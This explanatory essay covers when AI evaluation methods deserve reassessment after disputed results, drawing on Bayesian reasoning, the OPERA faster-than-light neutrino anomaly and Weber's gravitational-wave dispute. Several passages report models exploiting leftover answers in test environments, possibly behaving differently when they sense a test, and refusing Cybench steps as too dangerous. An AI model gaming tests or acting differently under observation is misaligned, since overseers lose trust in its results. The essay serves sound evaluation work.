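# When and how evaluation methods are reassessed after disputed capability or safety results

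## What an evaluation measures and what it means to dispute the result

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI model or of a product built around one. Evaluators give the model a set of problems or situations, record what it does, and publish a summary of the results. For example, they might report that the model solves 60% of a set of programming problems, or that it almost never lies to a user when pressured. AI companies use these findings when deciding whether to release a model, governments use them to judge risk, and customers use them to choose what to buy.

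People sometimes dispute an evaluation result because the score is far from what they expected, a second test points the other way, or an outsider finds mistakes in the test questions. There are at least two possible explanations. The model may really be as strong, weak, safe or dangerous as the result suggests, or something may have gone wrong in the measurement. Evaluators then need to work out when doubt about the method is justified, and how to investigate it without biasing the result towards the answer they want.

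### From a question to a published answer

The evaluation pipeline is everything between a question about a model and the published answer. It has no standard division. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guide from the US standards agency, divides it into three parts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) describe seven elements in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* and deliberately put them in no fixed order. Following the order in which the work happens helps in finding faults, since an early error affects everything after it.

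Nobody can observe "mathematical reasoning" directly, so evaluators have to use a stand-in. This is often a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark GSM8K uses grade-school word problems as a stand-in for multi-step mathematical reasoning and counts an answer only if it matches the official one exactly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability or tendency it is named after. It can fail before anyone runs the evaluation. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that, among those that defined their subject, 47.8% used a contested definition, with "harmlessness" a typical example. People can accept every score in such an evaluation and still dispute what the scores measure.

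A benchmark's items are its individual questions or tasks, and an item can be impossible as written. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line. The instructions require a script but don't specify where to save it, while the automatic check looks in one particular place, so a model can do the task properly and still fail.

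Elicitation covers the prompting, tools and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. A budget that is too small makes a model look weaker than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect on hacking exercises in *More compute, more capability*, counting the budget in tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). When it could use up to 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model had an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person around 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it had the same chance on tasks that take around 4 hours. A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

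Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that work through a problem in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. The software that connects the model to those tools is called a scaffold. An agent also needs a test environment with files, programs and perhaps a network connection. Material left in that environment can reveal the answer. Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tests by looking through the history of code changes from earlier attempts.

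Next, a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, marks each answer right or wrong. Graders can reject good answers. Anthropic's guide describes one that marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Fixing this and other faults, and using a looser scaffold, raised the score from 42% to 95%. When the grader is a language model, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government evaluators, recommends comparing the model's marks with human marks on a representative sample.

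Statistics reduce thousands of marks to a few numbers. The most common fault at this step is ignoring chance. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so some of the published gaps between models may be due to chance. The choice of summary also matters, because a reader who mistakes one for another will badly misjudge the model. If a model passes an item three times out of four, its chance of passing three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, and its chance of passing at least once in three tries is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

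The last step is interpretation, which turns a score into a claim about the world. For example, a model that does well on multiple-choice questions from medical exams does not necessarily have a doctor's expertise (Oxford Internet Institute, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*, 2025). In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) split this step into separate inferences: from the score to the capability, from the capability to usefulness in real work, and from the capability to safe deployment. Any of these can fail while the others hold. They cite a finding that software maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real programming repairs. The scores may accurately record which repairs pass the tests, but they are a poor guide to which repairs a project would accept.

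A pass or fail score doesn't show why a model failed an item. The model may have answered incorrectly, run out of budget, refused to try, or given a good answer that the grader rejected. To tell these apart, someone has to read the transcript, which is the full record of the model's reasoning, actions and tool outputs in one run.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability result describes what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". That qualification matters a good deal in disputes.

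Safety results come in two kinds. Some describe a model's propensities, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines as systematic tendencies in behaviour, such as biases and value alignment. Others are judgements about whether a risk is acceptable, and these usually draw on findings about both capabilities and propensities, as well as on facts about safeguards and users. *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of what models would do if they had dangerous tools, reports that general capability is largely decoupled from safety propensity, so a test of one cannot stand in for a test of the other.

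The distinction matters because the errors to worry about run in different directions. When the question is whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, the dangerous error is a capability score that is too low. A model that completes a task without cheating can do that task, but a failure shows only that the model failed with those prompts, tools and budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that it is difficult to show with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous, because performance depends so heavily on the test examples and the prompt.

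The dangerous error in a safety result is false reassurance, a finding that the model behaves well when it doesn't. More budget and better prompts won't necessarily expose this error. NAAIMES warns that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and that it may notice this without mentioning it. Good behaviour in the test would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Outcomes alone can also mislead. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same output as one that never considered it.

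Errors in the other direction also do harm. An inflated capability score misleads customers, and a false alarm about safety can hold back a harmless model for months. Which error is worse depends on the decision the result was meant to inform, so a dispute over the result is hard to settle without knowing what that decision was.

### A small example

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and 20 of them are impossible as written. A model solves 60 of the other 80. The grader marks all 20 impossible items as failures, so the reported score is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Without those items, the score is 60 out of 80, or 75%. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so the 15-point difference comes entirely from the test.

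If a share *b* of the items is impossible and the reported score is *r*, the score on the remaining items is *r* / (1 − *b*), which here is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Even a flawless model could have scored at most 80% on this benchmark.

Ordinary error bars would not have captured this error. The standard error of a 60% score on 100 items is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70%. The corrected score lies outside that interval because the error bars account for chance in which items the benchmark contains and how the model answers them, but not for items that nobody could answer. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 70%, the faulty items would have determined whether it had to apply them.

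The 75% describes only the 80 sound items. If someone repaired the 20 bad items and ran them again, the total could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how many the model solved. It would be 75% only if the model solved 15 of them, and it might solve fewer, since the bad items could easily have been the hard ones.

### Four ways to respond

People who doubt a result can repeat the run, re-analyse the data, reassess the pipeline or replace the method. They often misunderstand each other about which of these they have done.

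Repeating the run with the same items and settings can show whether the first result was a fluke or was affected by a server failing halfway through. It doesn't help with the benchmark that has 20 impossible items, because every new run would also score around 60%. These consistent scores might even make people more confident in the wrong number.

Re-analysis uses existing data and usually takes far fewer resources than a new run. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe running Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges, ten times. Performance was unexpectedly low. When they read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found that the agent had sometimes declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped partway through. Searching for words such as "sorry" found a few cases but missed others, because models phrase refusals in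 many ways. Some of the apparent lack of skill was therefore unwillingness, which is a propensity. The old transcripts could not show what the model would have scored if it had tried.

In the 100-item example, re-analysis might show that no model had ever passed those 20 items. That would strongly suggest the items are broken, because Anthropic's guide says that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is most often broken. It wouldn't prove it, because an impossible item and a very hard one look the same in a table of scores.

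Settling such a dispute takes a reassessment, which is a check of the evaluation pipeline. Dubois and colleagues ask, "Can I trust that the evaluation worked as intended?" Answering that may involve re-reading old transcripts, solving the items by hand, raising the computing budget, or giving the grader answers already known to be correct. Anthropic recommends keeping a reference solution for every item, meaning a working answer that passes the grader. Trying to write one for each of the 20 suspect items would have exposed the problem quickly. NAAIMES advises evaluators who find a fault to document it, decide whether to re-run the affected parts, and record what they changed. If a reassessment finds nothing wrong, there is more reason to trust the original result.

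Correcting a result also makes it possible to skew it. Someone who wanted a higher score would naturally check the model's 40 failures, remove the 20 impossible items and report 75%, with no reason to check the 60 passes. But if the model had found the answers to 10 of those 60 items in the test environment, 75% would be too high, even though every correction was right. The score on the items that were both possible and fairly tested would be 50 out of 70, or about 71%.

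Replacing the method means building a different benchmark or changing how performance is measured. AISI changed its measurement when it began to report a curve of performance against computing budget instead of a single score. Replacement makes sense when the problem is what the evaluation was designed to measure, or when the leading models all score so close to the top that the test no longer separates them. However, the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones, and a replacement can leave the original dispute unresolved. If a new benchmark gave the model in the example 70%, that result alone wouldn't show whether the first 60% was a mistake or a sound score on a harder set of problems.

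## When a surprising result is a reason to doubt the method

Evaluators can't inspect an evaluation pipeline thoroughly after every run, so they need a way to choose which results to investigate. In practice, they mostly recheck surprising scores and report expected ones without further checks. A surprising result can be strong evidence of a fault, but an expected result is only weak evidence that the method works.

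### How often a method is right

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs, a view known as reliabilism. Good eyesight in daylight is reliable in this sense, but wishful thinking is not, even when it happens to produce a true belief.

An evaluation method's process reliability is how often it gives the right answer across the cases it is meant for. A grader that marks every answer correct will accurately score a model that solves everything, but the grader is still useless. Even a good method sometimes gives a wrong answer, so a single result can't settle whether a method is reliable. Evaluators also need a track record, or an argument about how the method's parts work.

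Judging a method by its track record raises a problem that Earl Conee and Richard Feldman describe in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). Only a type of process has a success rate, since a single event happens once, but every event belongs to many types. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes there is a maple nearby. Her process counts as eyesight, as eyesight in good light, and as recognition of a familiar tree, and these types have different success rates. If the type is very broad, her belief gets the same rating as one based on a blurry glimpse at dusk. If it is so narrow that only this one event fits, the process is either 100% or 0% reliable, depending on whether she was right. Conee and Feldman argue that reliabilists have no principled way to choose the type, and philosophers still disagree about whether anyone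 has found one.

Whenever evaluators change a prompt or a tool, their estimate of the chance of a fault depends on which past evaluations they compare the new one with. Suppose a team has rechecked 40 of its evaluations and found that 38 gave the right answer. For the next one, it rewrites the prompt and gives the model a web browser. Only five of the earlier 40 gave the model tools, including both that gave wrong answers, and none used this browser. The new run belongs with all the team's evaluations, with those that use tools, and with those that use this browser, but the chance of a fault is 5% based on the first group, 40% based on the second, and unknown based on the third.

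The team has to avoid simply picking the most flattering description, but it doesn't have to solve the philosophical problem. A sensible habit is to use the broadest set of past runs that share every component likely to affect the error rate, and to admit when that set is small. A new prompt probably makes little difference to a grader that only compares numbers, so the grader's old record still applies. A browser lets the model look up answers, so a clean record from runs without a browser is very weak evidence that runs with one are free of leaks.

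### The probability of a fault

Bayes' theorem turns a track record into the probability that a particular result came from a faulty pipeline. Write F for "the pipeline has a serious fault" and S for "the result is surprising". Then

P(F | S) = P(S | F) P(F) / [P(S | F) P(F) + P(S | not F) P(not F)]

Suppose that 10% of a team's pipelines have a serious fault, that a faulty pipeline gives a surprising result 40% of the time, and that a sound one does so 2% of the time. The probability of a fault after a surprising result is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.018), or about 69%. After an expected result it is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.882), or about 6%. The same figures are easier to follow as counts of 1,000 evaluations:

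| | Surprising result | Expected result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty pipeline | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Sound pipeline | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 58 | 942 | 1,000 |

A single surprising result makes a fault more likely than not. An expected result only lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to 6%, which is not nearly enough to certify the method. Of the team's 100 faulty pipelines, 60 produce expected results, so the team would miss those 60 if it investigated only surprising results.

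The answer depends heavily on the inputs. With the 5% fault rate from the team's whole record, a surprise raises the probability of a fault to 51%. With the 40% rate from its tool-using runs, a surprise raises it to 93%. The 2% figure deserves the most scrutiny because it is the rate at which sound pipelines surprise the team, and so depends on how well the team forecasts. If that rate is 20%, which could well happen when models are improving quickly, a surprise only raises the fault probability from 10% to 18%, so a team that forecasts badly has less reason to blame its method for a surprise.

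A surprising result is also evidence about the model, and the calculation above leaves that out. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann deal with both at once in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), where they model a witness or instrument of unknown reliability. In their simplest version, a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one reports "yes" with some fixed probability *a*, whatever the truth is. If the claim has prior probability *h* and the source has prior probability *r* of being reliable, then after a "yes":

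P(source reliable) = hr / [hr + a(1 − r)]

P(claim true) = h[r + a(1 − r)] / [hr + a(1 − r)]

Setting *h* = 2%, *r* = 90% and *a* = 40% reproduces the earlier example, in which the chance that the source is unreliable rises to 69%. The chance that the claim is true also rises, from 2% to 32%. A surprising result can reasonably make someone much more suspicious of the instrument and much more open to the claim at the same time, so a strange result may be both "probably an error" and "worth taking seriously".

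How much a second "yes" supports a claim depends on which instrument it comes from and how that instrument could fail. If it comes from a separate instrument with independent faults, confidence in the claim rises to 92% and confidence in each instrument recovers to 88%. If it comes from the same instrument, and a fault would make that instrument's readings random each time, confidence in the claim rises to only 54%. If a fault would push every reading the same way, the second "yes" adds nothing and confidence in the claim stays at 32%. The benchmark with 20 impossible items had this last kind of fault, since every new run would have scored around 60%.

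### When a check is worth its cost

A high probability of a fault isn't enough to justify a check. Some faults don't matter, and some checks have little chance of finding them. A simple rule is to check when

p × d × L > C

where *p* is the probability of a fault, *d* is the chance that the check finds it if it is there, *L* is the loss that finding it would avoid, and *C* is the cost of the check.

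Suppose a two-week check costs $20,000 and has a 50% chance of finding a fault if there is one. If an error in a published ranking would do $100,000 of damage, the check is worth about $34,000 after a surprising result and about $3,000 after an expected one, so the team should investigate only the surprising result. Now suppose everyone expected a model to be found safe to release, it was, and a false assurance would cost $10 million. The probability of a fault is still 6%, but the check is worth about $320,000, or 16 times its cost. With these numbers, an expected result deserves a check whenever the avoidable loss is above roughly $630,000. For many safety findings, the avoidable loss would be well above that.

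*L* includes only the loss that the check could prevent. If a company would release the model whatever the evaluators found, *L* is zero and the check is a waste of money, at least for that decision.

A check that finds nothing lowers the probability of a fault, though often by less than people expect. After a surprising result, one clean check of this kind lowers it from 69% to 53%. Under the rule, checking should stop when the next check's expected benefit no longer justifies the effort. Nobody knows *p*, *d* or *L* precisely, so in practice the rule is most useful for deciding the order of checks, starting with those that take little effort and are likely to find a fault.

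### What should start a reassessment

A trigger is an event or reading that starts a reassessment. Its strength depends on how many times more often it appears when there is a fault than when there isn't. In the worked example, this ratio was 20, because a surprise was 40% likely with a fault and 2% likely without one.

A surprising result is strong evidence against the method when it conflicts with a well-established theory. No such theory predicts what a new AI model will score, so a surprising score normally conflicts with a trend line or someone's forecast, and the model may simply be better or worse than expected. An internal contradiction is a stronger reason to doubt the method, for example if a model does reliably worse when it gets a larger budget for the same tasks.

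When two evaluators disagree, their evaluations almost certainly differ in some way, but the disagreement is poor evidence about which one is at fault, if either is. AISI's results on computing budgets suggest that two teams could publish very different scores for the same model and both be correct. The disagreement becomes good evidence of a fault if it persists after the teams have matched their prompts, tools and budgets, though the outlier isn't necessarily the one with the mistake.

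Odd patterns across items are often the best evidence in the scores themselves that the method is at fault. For example, weak models may pass items that every strong model fails, or all the failures may have the same answer format. Real gaps in ability sometimes produce such patterns, but a broken grader routinely does.

Transcripts can provide the strongest evidence, since they may show the fault happening. If the grader rejects a correct answer, or the model opens a file containing the solution, the evaluation has a fault, and the only remaining question is how much of the benchmark it affects. One transcript isn't enough to tell, since the fault might affect one item or half of them.

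Challenges from outside vary the most in how much evidence they provide. If a critic names an item and shows why its official answer is wrong, evaluators can verify the claim in minutes. Saying that the score can't possibly be right mostly repeats that it is surprising, and evaluators who treat this as new evidence are counting the same surprise twice. A company whose model scored badly has a motive to complain whether or not the test was fair, so the existence of its complaint is weak evidence that the test was flawed, though the content might still be decisive.

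### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In 2011 a team of physicists reported particles travelling faster than light. They had already checked their equipment for months, and it took about five more months to find the fault that had produced the result.

Neutrinos are particles that rarely interact with matter. The OPERA experiment, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, set out to observe one kind of neutrino turning into another, using a beam from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The original proposal didn't include measuring the neutrinos' speed, according to Nautilus' *The Data That Threatened to Break Physics*, which is based on an interview with OPERA's former leader, Antonio Ereditato. The physicist Matt Strassler wrote on his blog *Of Particular Significance* that this was a reason for caution, because the experimenters were using a detector for something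 nobody had designed it to do.

The team set out to measure the distance and the flight time very precisely. Surveyors measured the distance, about 730 km, to within 20 cm. GPS receivers and atomic clocks linked the timing at CERN and Gran Sasso, and the German metrology institute verified the link independently. At Gran Sasso, the time signal then travelled from the surface to the underground detector through 8.3 km of optical fibre. CERN made the neutrinos from proton pulses lasting 10.5 microseconds, so the team couldn't tell when any particular neutrino had left. Instead, it compared the shape of the pulses with the arrival times of about 16,000 neutrinos.

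Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4. Light travels about 18 metres in 60.7 nanoseconds. The implied speed was about 25 parts per million faster than light, which relativity does not allow.

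The overall significance of OPERA's result was 6.0 standard deviations. If the error estimates were right, chance would produce a discrepancy that large about twice in a billion tries. For comparison, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* describes how particle physicists in the 1960s accepted three standard deviations as the sign of a new particle, then moved to four when someone pointed out that they plotted enough graphs each year to produce three-standard-deviation effects by chance. But a significance level accounts only for errors the experimenters have thought of and estimated, so it can't rule out a fault they missed.

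Ereditato told Nautilus that he had his colleagues check and recheck the timing, the receivers and the rest of the measurement chain from spring until September. They found nothing that explained the effect. Then rumours began to spread, and a large majority of the collaboration voted to announce the result. They presented it as an anomaly at CERN on 23 September 2011, invited other physicists to scrutinise it, and declined to offer any theoretical interpretation.

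Few physicists believed OPERA's claim that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. Amelino-Camelia (2012), in *Phenomenology of Philosophy of Science*, recalls putting the odds against it at about ten thousand to one. He based a factor of a thousand on experience, since perhaps one in a thousand truly shocking results survives scrutiny, and the rest on other evidence about neutrinos. These are rough guesses, but they show where a prior probability can come from. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within about two parts in a billion, although at much lower energies. Cohen and Glashow, in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities* (2011), calculated that neutrinos as fast as OPERA's should lose much of their energy in flight by producing pairs of electrons and positrons. ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, looked for this in the same beam. *A search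 for the analogue to Cherenkov radiation by high energy neutrinos* (2011) reports that it found no such events and set a limit about 2,000 times smaller than the excess OPERA had claimed.

This was good evidence because it didn't depend on OPERA's clocks. It wasn't quite conclusive, as Amelino-Camelia points out, because the calculation assumed that relativity fails in one particular way.

Critics of the measurement itself focused on the statistics, because inferring a 60-nanosecond shift from pulses more than 10,000 nanoseconds long looked risky. In October and November, CERN sent pulses only about 3 nanoseconds long, which let the team match each neutrino to its pulse. Twenty usable neutrinos arrived, on average, 62.1 ± 3.7 nanoseconds early. This removed the statistical objection, and Ereditato remembers starting to feel fear. But the new test used the same fibre and underground clock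 as the old one, so it would reproduce any error caused by a fault in them.

In December the team measured the delay in the optical fibre again. Adam and colleagues report in the final version of their paper that it was about 73 nanoseconds longer than when they had last measured it, in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February they had traced the difference to a badly connected optical cable. Less light reached the receiver, so it took longer to respond, and the underground clock ran behind. Neutrinos therefore got time stamps that were too early. When the team reconnected the cable, the delay returned to its old value.

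The OPERA team also found that the detector's clock ran fast by 0.124 parts per million. The clock was reset every 0.6 seconds, and the error grew to as much as 74 nanoseconds before each reset. This made the flight time look longer, which hid part of the first fault's effect. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, and their speed was not significantly different from that of light. If the clock had run somewhat faster, the two errors would have almost cancelled, OPERA would have published an unremarkable speed, and quite possibly nobody would have found either fault.

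The loose cable found in early 2012 might have come loose after the data were collected. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012) settled this in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, using 306 muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, that had passed through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector called LVD. The detectors are a fixed distance apart, about 160 metres, so a change in the muons' apparent crossing time would mean that one of the clocks had shifted. OPERA's timing was off by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds from August 2008 to December 2011, a period that covers all the data behind the claim. The test didn't depend on neutrinos from CERN or on any assumption about how fast neutrinos travel.

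Meanwhile, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reported seven neutrinos from the short pulses. ICARUS shared OPERA's beam and GPS link but had its own timing equipment underground. Its neutrinos arrived 0.3 nanoseconds early, with uncertainties of 4.9 and 9.0, so the problem was probably in the equipment that the two experiments didn't share. CERN ran short pulses again in May 2012. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012) reports that, with upgraded timing, OPERA's neutrinos arrived 0.6 nanoseconds early, with uncertainties of 0.4 and 3.0. In June, CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* announced that all four experiments at Gran Sasso had results consistent with the speed of light.

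The physicists who doubted OPERA's result correctly suspected a fault but misjudged where it was. Amelino-Camelia counts more than 200 papers about the anomaly in six months, and notes that the community hadn't suspected the actual fault. Ereditato would have expected a bad connection to give no signal, rather than a late one. The generality problem also arises here in practice. The fibre's measured delay was accurate for the system of 2007, when the cable was properly connected, but the data came from 2009 to 2011, after the system had changed without anyone knowing.

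### Does this make theories impossible to refute?

If physicists respond to every violation of relativity by suspecting a cable, it's hard to see how any experiment could count against relativity. The physicist Pierre Duhem identified the basis of this problem more than a century ago. An experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, as Dietrich and Honenberger explain in *Duhem's problem revisited* (2020). It tests the hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions, such as that the clocks work, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. *The Duhem-Quine Thesis Reconsidered* (2013) sets out the objection that critics drew from this, that a theory is falsifiable only if scientists arbitrarily decide to blame it instead of an auxiliary assumption.

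Yudkowsky, in *I Defy the Data!* (2007), argues that when a theory is solid enough, an experimental error is more likely, so people should be free to reject the result without saying what went wrong and wait for it to fail to replicate. Ereditato took nearly the opposite view, telling Nautilus that "the worst data are better than the best theory." Yudkowsky has the better case on the probabilities, and most physicists did in effect reject OPERA's result. But nobody could learn the correct measurement just by disbelieving the reported one, and the team needed Ereditato's attitude to keep looking for a specific cause.

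A theory can still be refuted when its defenders heavily doubt a result against it, as long as further evidence can overcome their doubt. In the Bovens and Hartmann model, with the same reliability figures as before, each supporting report from an independent instrument multiplies the odds in favour of the claim that contradicts the theory by 23.5. Three reports would turn odds of ten thousand to one against the claim into slightly better than even, and a fourth would raise them to about 30 to one in favour. The theory becomes impossible to refute only if its defenders give the claim no chance at all, or if they raise their estimate of the fault rate every time another experiment disagrees with them. Physicists do sometimes accept a shocking result. Strassler could think of one in his own career, the discovery that the expansion of the universe is speeding up.

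The philosopher Deborah Mayo objects in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that this kind of calculation doesn't show which assumption to blame. She has a point, since two people with different priors can blame different assumptions for the same anomaly. She proposes testing the auxiliary assumptions separately, by looking for the distinctive pattern that each kind of error would leave. For example, if OPERA's cable had been loose during the experiment, the muon timings would have had to shift by about 73 nanoseconds in the same years, whether or not relativity is true. If they hadn't, the cable would have been a poor explanation. Bayes' theorem is more useful earlier, for deciding whether to look for a fault at all.

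The philosopher Karl Popper similarly held that scientists may rescue a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption only if the change makes the whole system easier to test. In *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021), Boyd raises the matching problem of how to tell a legitimate reason for excluding data from an excuse. She says disagreement with the experimenters' expectations is clearly not a legitimate reason. A surprising result can justify inspecting the apparatus, but it should be discarded only if there is a fault.

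AI evaluators should be more careful than physicists about blaming their instruments, because far less evidence supports their expectations than supports relativity. An evaluator who thinks a score is impossibly high should be able to name a fault that would explain it, such as answers left in the test environment, and describe what the transcripts would look like if that were the cause. If the transcripts don't look like that, the suspicion should weaken. This helps keep evaluators from making endless excuses to dismiss a result, but it doesn't stop them from looking harder for errors when a result is unwelcome.

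## How a method can be checked without assuming the disputed answer

OPERA's team could test its clocks with cosmic-ray muons because nobody disputed how muons travel. There may be no undisputed signal for testing an instrument built to find something new. If the instrument finds nothing, either the thing doesn't exist or the instrument doesn't work, and people who disagree about whether the thing exists will usually also disagree about whether the instrument works.

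### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, called this problem the experimenters' regress. His argument has four steps:

1. Finding out whether a new phenomenon exists takes a good detector.
2. A good detector is one that gives the correct result.
3. The correct result is a detection if the phenomenon exists, and no detection if it doesn't.
4. So nobody can tell whether the detector is good without already knowing whether the phenomenon exists, which is what they built the detector to find out.

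This rarely causes trouble with familiar quantities. If a voltmeter reads zero on a fresh battery, everyone agrees the voltmeter is broken. In harder cases the argument depends mostly on step 2, which assumes that the only sign of a good detector is the result it gives in the disputed experiment. Collins defends this assumption by saying there are no formal criteria for deciding whether an apparatus works. He concludes that scientists escape the circle by negotiation, and that the outcome depends on careers, prestige and how useful a result is for future work. He isn't accusing anyone of cheating, and Boyd notes that the regress would remain even if all fraud stopped.

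Boyd retells a dispute from the 1660s that fits the pattern. Christiaan Huygens built an air pump and found that when he pumped the air out around a tube of water, ordinary water fell but water purged of dissolved air stayed up. Huygens took this as a sign that his pump was good, but Robert Boyle attributed it to a leak, since leftover air would hold the water up. Robert Hooke reproduced the effect in London in 1663, but Boyle still wasn't satisfied, because that pump had no gauge to show how much air was left. Boyle was right to want a gauge, because it would have let them test the pump without first agreeing on how the water should behave.

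### Weber's gravitational waves

Collins's main example, which is more recent, is the search for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space predicted by Einstein's general theory of relativity. Around 1970 Joseph Weber, at the University of Maryland, reported detecting them with large metal bars, which should vibrate very slightly when a wave passes. Heat also makes the bars vibrate constantly, so Weber looked for moments when the vibrations of two separate bars jumped at the same time. Researchers looked for the waves in six other experiments and didn't find them.

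Collins argues that those six failures couldn't settle the matter. The critics' experiments weren't strict replications of Weber's, and their failure to find waves counted against him only if their detectors could have picked one up. Nobody could demonstrate that with a real wave, because the dispute was about whether anyone had ever detected one. The dispute still ended by about 1975. In Physics Today's *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, one critic wrote that Weber's group had published "no credible evidence at all". Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, asked how the dispute could have ended given the regress, and gave his answer in the subtitle, *The Social Destruction of a Physical Phenomenon*.

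### Franklin's strategies

Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of physics, replies that the physicists had good reasons. He has collected ten strategies experimenters use to argue that a result is correct, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article he co-wrote illustrates most of them.

Some checks compare an instrument's output with something already known. A physicist with a new spectrometer can check that it reproduces the Balmer series, a familiar pattern of lines in hydrogen's light. If a chemist suspends a sample in oil, the oil's own spectrum should appear along with the sample's. A biologist can inject fluid into a cell and check that the microscope shows the cell changing shape as expected.

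Other checks rule out alternative explanations. Scientists who reported electric discharges in Saturn's rings ruled out lightning, dust and defects in the data link. Occasionally the result itself makes a malfunction implausible. Galileo's crude telescope might well have produced false spots of light near Jupiter, but it was unlikely to produce spots that went through eclipses and obeyed Kepler's third law.

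The remaining strategies bring in a well-tested theory of the instrument or the phenomenon, statistics, blind analysis (fixing the analysis while the result is hidden), or a second instrument that works differently. For example, biologists see the same dense bodies in cells through several kinds of microscope, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if different physical processes all produced the same false pattern.

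Investigators can use nearly all of these strategies without knowing the disputed answer. The main exception is explaining the result with a theory of the phenomenon, which doesn't help when that theory is in dispute. Boyd treats calibration, the elimination of plausible errors and (where relevant) sound statistics as necessary; blind analysis and independent confirmation as desirable; and reproducing known artefacts or manipulating the object as optional.

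Franklin then applies the list to Weber. The critics couldn't produce a gravitational wave, so they calibrated their detectors by injecting acoustic pulses of known energy as a substitute. Their detectors found the pulses, but Weber's method of analysis did not, whether he or his critics applied it. Weber worried that the critics' linear algorithm would miss real waves, so the critics also ran his nonlinear algorithm on their own data and still found nothing. They also searched for pulses longer than expected, and exchanged data and programs to check one another's work. Weber admitted to a programming error that had created false coincidences between his detectors.

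He had also reported coincidences between two detectors whose data turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. This is probably the most damaging item on the list. A gravitational wave travels at the speed of light and crosses the Earth in less than a twentieth of a second, so no wave could have caused those coincidences. A procedure that finds them will do so whether or not waves exist, and we can recognize this flaw without knowing what a real wave looks like.

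Collins answers that the calibration need not have ended the dispute, because Weber could have denied that the substitute pulses mimic gravitational waves, and would have held out longer if he had. Collins is right that logic didn't force Weber to accept the test. But refusing it would have committed him to an odd kind of wave, which his own apparatus could register even though it missed pulses of known energy, and which six other detectors missed even when the critics tried his algorithm. He would have needed a reason to believe in such a wave beyond the fact that it saved his result.

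Franklin accepts that neither his strategies nor any fixed combination of them guarantees a correct result. He also accepts that physicists applied no formal rule to Weber's results, such as one that rejects a result for four errors but not for three. In a 2016 joint publication with Franklin, which Boyd quotes, Collins accepted that such criteria are necessary for establishing a new phenomenon but held that they aren't sufficient "where dispute runs deep". Their positions are therefore fairly close, since both men accept that reaching a verdict takes judgement as well as evidence, but they disagree about how much judgement is usually needed.

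### Checks that rest on earlier checks

Boyd replies that Collins treats checking the instrument and running the experiment as the same activity. Large experiments separate the two with a commissioning period, in which the team tests the apparatus and fixes its faults before taking any data that will count towards the result.

Her example is KATRIN, an experiment in Karlsruhe that measures the mass of the neutrino. It uses tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that emits an electron and a neutrino when it decays. If the neutrino has mass, slightly less energy is left for the electron, which distorts the top end of the electrons' energy spectrum. In 2016 the team tested the alignment of the magnets, and in 2017 it tested the energy measurement with radioactive krypton. Then it let in tritium at 0.5% of the planned activity.

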